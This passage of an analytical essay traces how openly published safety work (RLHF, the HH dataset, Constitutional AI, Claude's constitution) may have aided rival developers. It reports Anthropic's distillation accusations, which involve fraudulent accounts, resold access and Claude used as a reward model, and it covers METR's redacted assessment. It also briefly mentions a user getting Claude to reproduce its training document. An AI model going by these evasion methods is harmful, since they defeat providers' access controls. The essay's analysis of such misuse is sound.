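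Ren and colleagues' results help distinguish the two halves of the HH dataset. The helpfulness pairs are examples of answers people like, and scores on tests of that quality correlate closely with capability. The harmlessness pairs are more like the jailbreak tests, on which more capable models did slightly worse. Releasing only the harmlessness half would probably have helped competitors less, though assistants trained on it alone would have been nearly useless.

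*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as an example of safety work that also improves performance. It distinguishes research that advances the world's most capable systems from research that helps a rival catch up, and also covers leaks of sensitive information and opportunities for sabotage.

Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas easier to share than the others: research on verification, such as ways to check how much computing power a country has used, and shared protocols, such as standards for reporting accidents. A rival could not learn how to train a better model from either. Shared software and computing facilities are riskier because they can also support capabilities research, although Bucknall and colleagues note that the extra help may be small when so much similar software already exists.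 The effect of a published training recipe likewise depends on what was already available.

Safety work can also speed up development by removing obstacles. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. If so, even safety research that leaves test scores unchanged could help companies develop AI faster.

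### The effect of inventing RLHF

Christiano and Habryka mostly argued about what would have happened if safety researchers had never developed RLHF. Probably either another group would have invented it later or companies would have used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

Schulman's account suggests that the second alternative could have produced something close to ChatGPT. Christiano also thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good himself, since Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him it would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted evidence from a team with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers, but there was hardly any because so many of the early experts had worked together.

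Inventing the method probably brought capable assistants forward, perhaps by months. Anthropic's publications contributed very little to that effect, since they appeared years later, but some of Anthropic's founders share responsibility for the earlier work. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, was Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017 and persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first project instead of simulating it.

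### The effect of publishing the recipe

If Anthropic had kept its papers private, developers would still have had the InstructGPT paper, whose training sequence Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat library later followed.

Anthropic's method contributed little or nothing to ChatGPT. Schulman traced ChatGPT to OpenAI's instruction-following models and to WebGPT, an earlier project on answering questions using a web browser. ChatGPT's base model, GPT-3.5, finished training at the beginning of 2022, before Anthropic's April paper. OpenAI worked on the chat assistant for most of that year, so its staff could have learned details from the paper, but they already had a working method and their own preference comparisons.

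Anthropic's methods had more influence where OpenAI had published no equivalent. Meta adapted context distillation, and Google and DeepSeek drew on Constitutional AI. DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI is the clearest case of an Anthropic safety method improving a competitor's product. Other researchers would probably have tried AI feedback soon, because it is much cheaper than human feedback, but Anthropic's paper gave them a tested procedure. Constitutional AI therefore probably sped up other developers more than the RLHF paper did.

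### The effect of releasing the data

Without Anthropic's HH dataset, open-model groups in early 2023 would still have had OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and web-based answers, Stanford Human Preferences, and StackExchange votes. They would have had no comparable data on harmful requests and very few comparisons from real conversations with an assistant. OpenAssistant released rankings later in 2023, and UltraFeedback followed that autumn. The HH dataset therefore saved several months at most for small groups that wanted to train a reward model.

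It is less clear that those months produced better assistants. Koala did no better when its developers added the HH dataset and other open data. Meta was paying for far more comparisons of its own, and OpenAI did not need the data.

In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the release may have helped some developers catch up, but there is no sign that it advanced the most capable systems. Catching up can still increase competition, which leaves a leading company less time to be careful. But in early 2023 the groups that relied most on Anthropic's data were students, volunteers and small companies, and their assistants were much weaker than ChatGPT.

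The data could also have sped up progress indirectly by helping researchers develop better training methods. DPO is the most important candidate, since its developers tested it on the HH dataset. But they could also test it on OpenAI's summary comparisons, so DPO would very probably have appeared at about the same time without Anthropic's data.

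## Copied outputs, published principles and withheld methods

In 2022 a company could download Anthropic's HH dataset to help its models tell good answers from bad ones. By 2026 Claude was a much better source, because it can write answers, grade them and explain its grades. Using Claude this way requires an account but no access to its weights or training data. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, and its commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's output. Anthropic says that several Chinese companies trained models on Claude's output despite these restrictions.

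### Sixteen million exchanges

The first detailed accusation appeared in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic wrote that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had used the results to improve their own models:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
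|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents, which carry out long tasks on their own |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%.

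Anthropic attributed the traffic using IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the records behind these claims, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

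OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints earlier that month, according to TechInformed. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

### Claude as a reward model

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, but it included the use of Claude that most resembled how developers use the HH dataset. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

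A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. Suppose one gives up to four points for accuracy, three for completeness and three for clarity. The developer's model writes two answers to the same question, and Claude gives the first eight points and the second five. The developer can use those scores as rewards, or record the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. Recording the answers this way produces a preference pair like the ones Anthropic published in 2022, except that Claude judges the answers instead of a crowdworker.

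Claude can grade the latest answers from the model a developer is training, and grade new ones after every round. This is an important advantage over downloading public preference pairs, which contain some other model's responses. A rubric also makes the standard explicit, whereas the HH dataset records only which reply won.

If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to compare pairs of answers, it would have collected about as many judgements as the HH dataset contains. The real number is probably lower because the exchanges also included other tasks, though a single request can cover several answers and so yield more than one judgement.

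It is hard to say how much DeepSeek gained from Claude's grading. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek's own model, with six votes per question, scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RewardBench, so Claude was not obviously a much better judge then. Claude has improved greatly since, but Anthropic has not published any estimate of the grading's effect on DeepSeek's models.

### From three companies to seven

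In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for five of them. The periods differ, so the last column gives a rough daily average:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
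| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as their own models' work, so not every exchange was an attempt to make training data. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training, but doesn't say what fraction.

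The companies again sought Claude's judgements, among other things. Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of some answers. Alibaba mostly collected Claude's written reasoning for supervised fine-tuning, according to Anthropic.

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. In 2023 open-model groups had trained on ChatGPT conversations that users posted on ShareGPT, and by 2026 people were buying and selling such conversations. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models, probably to collect its users' conversations.

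The American government made a similar accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Caixin Global, 2026). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted in CyberScoop).

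The published numbers can't support a claim that strong. A count of exchanges shows how much a company asked, but the effect on its models also depends on how it used the answers and what it could have achieved without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it gives no figures.

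### What the accused companies and their defenders say

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed covered the February accusation. Alibaba had not replied when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about a separate accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic named SenseTime itself three months later.

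Moonshot answered in July, after releasing its Kimi K3 model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as denying that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. He credited original changes to its design, including a new optimizer, which he said got twice as much out of the same training data. Dean Ball of OpenAI disliked K3's open release but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

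American officials had accused Moonshot of copying several models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days must be a world record. This is a good answer to the charge that K3 was built on Fable, but not to Anthropic's later claim, which is about the older Opus models and exchanges that began in May.

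China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and notes in its introduction that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use to learn from one another, and that it threatened countermeasures.

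Independent critics also object to treating distillation as theft. Helen Toner of the Georgetown center told a Senate committee in April that it is "not inherently nefarious". Toner (2026) gave the example of Google distilling its Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and said academics often distil commercial models for research. Erik Cambria, an AI professor in Singapore, told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry". Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested the February disclosure was timed to help the case for restricting chip sales to China.

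Others found the complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries for training.

Anthropic acknowledges in both its reports that distillation is an ordinary method, but objects to the lack of permission and the fraud. The critics' best argument is therefore about where permission should be required, and why a company that trained on other people's writing should get to decide. The false accounts are harder to defend because, if Anthropic is right about them, the accused companies went to great lengths to hide what their defenders call normal practice.

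### What the terms of use can prevent

Anthropic released the HH dataset under the MIT licence, so a competitor could legally train a commercial product on it, but the company's terms forbid competitors from doing the same with Claude's answers. OpenAI has a similar rule, which had already deterred businesses from using datasets such as UltraFeedback. According to Mahmood, a policy researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, Google, Anthropic and xAI have accused Chinese companies of breaking their terms by distilling their models.

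These rules depend on contract because copyright probably gives laboratories little protection. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and lawyers at Winston & Strawn concluded in 2025 that a laboratory likely doesn't own the copyright in its model's outputs. TechInformed reports their view and concludes that a company in Anthropic's position would have to rely on its terms of service.

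A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. A company that opened an account under a false name broke the terms, but one that bought transcripts from a vendor may never have accepted them. Using stolen payment cards is illegal whatever the account is for. But the suspects in these cases are mostly in China, where an American company would struggle to enforce any legal claim. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, doubted that a White House memo condemning the campaigns would frighten Chinese laboratories.

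Anthropic has relied more on technical barriers. Claude now summarizes its reasoning before showing it, which makes a transcript less useful for training but also hides the original reasoning from customers and researchers who aren't trying to copy it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that early results showed its measures cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Some customers had to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Both figures are Anthropic's own measurements.

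### A constitution that anyone may copy

While Anthropic was making Claude's outputs harder to copy, it published the principles behind them in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. The text came out on 21 January under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it without permission or credit.

Some of Claude's constitution had leaked through the model before Anthropic published the official version. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the official version at more than 35,000 tokens, or roughly 26,000 words at the usual rate of about three-quarters of a word per token. The constitution in the 2022 paper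 had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026), which compares later versions with its own proposal.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. It first appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI put it under CC0 in February 2025.

Another developer could use either text to try Constitutional AI. For example, it could give an open-weight model a passage from Claude's constitution and thousands of pairs of answers, have the model pick the answer in each pair that better follows the passage, and train a reward model on those choices. It could also have the model write example conversations that follow the principles, and use them for supervised fine-tuning. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic itself uses the document to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

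However, the quality of the verdicts depends on the model that applies the principles. The Fudan University group's reward model, for example, can't tell that an Iraqi pastry isn't porridge, and a principle in favour of honesty would not help it do so. A developer that copies the constitution gets Anthropic's aims, but Claude's grades also reflect Claude's knowledge. This is one reason a company might pay for thousands of fake accounts even though the principles are free.

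The constitution also doesn't explain how to train a model to follow it. Another developer would have to work out how many examples to generate, how to mix them with other data, which conflicts between principles to train on, and how to check that the training had worked. In 2022 Anthropic published a few principles with a detailed account of the method. Its principles are now about 75 times as long, but Chalkidis found that the company no longer gives even basic figures for the preference data behind its models.

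Documented cases of other developers training on either text are hard to find. In 2023, by contrast, several companies named the HH dataset in their model cards. This is weak evidence that nobody has trained on the texts, because CC0 requires no credit and a developer who rewrote the text would leave little trace. Claude's constitution had also been public for less than a year by December 2026. *Living constitutions* analyses it by close reading, which helps people who want to know what Anthropic intends, whether or not anyone trains on the constitution.

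### Evidence that only the evaluator saw

AI developers now commonly publish their aims but keep their methods private. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published the same details for InstructGPT a year earlier. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" work about generative AI.

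Anthropic explained its reasons for secrecy most clearly in November 2026, in connection with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this confidential material "could accelerate other AI developers".

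METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. A short summary from a trusted evaluator might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but other experts could reasonably interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and they can't examine what was redacted.

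In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. The two organizations differed on one point, because METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't examine all the data behind this disagreement.

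### How far this departs from 2022

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues wanted many outside experts to be able to check safety results for themselves. In the METR assessment, one outside organization checked the evidence, and everyone else has to rely on its account. That is much better than no outside check, but far from the community of testers that Bai and colleagues had in mind.

Anthropic's view of other developers has changed more. In 2022 Bai and colleagues hoped that rivals would use Anthropic's methods to make their own models safer, but in 2026 Anthropic treated the chance that rivals would learn something as a reason for secrecy.

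This is only a partial reversal. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, and evidence about how AI speeds up AI development is much closer to that than the HH dataset is. A method that greatly speeds up AI research could also do far more damage if used carelessly than the HH dataset could. But the same evidence shows both how dangerous the acceleration is and how to bring it about. Redactions that prevent a dangerous race also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders who can't see the redacted passages can't tell which purpose the redactions mainly serve.

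After reports that American officials might ban businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in a statement that the company published in July 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", the term Anthropic researchers had used for alignment data four years earlier.

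His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that a ban on open weights would not prevent this, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. He wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he believed could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, though not past them. On this view, copying is harmful because it helps a rival state, and the harm is the same whether or not the resulting model is released.

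Amodei's second fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because the developer can't monitor their use or take them back. An open letter from technology companies had argued that open models make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the testing would have to include China to be effective.
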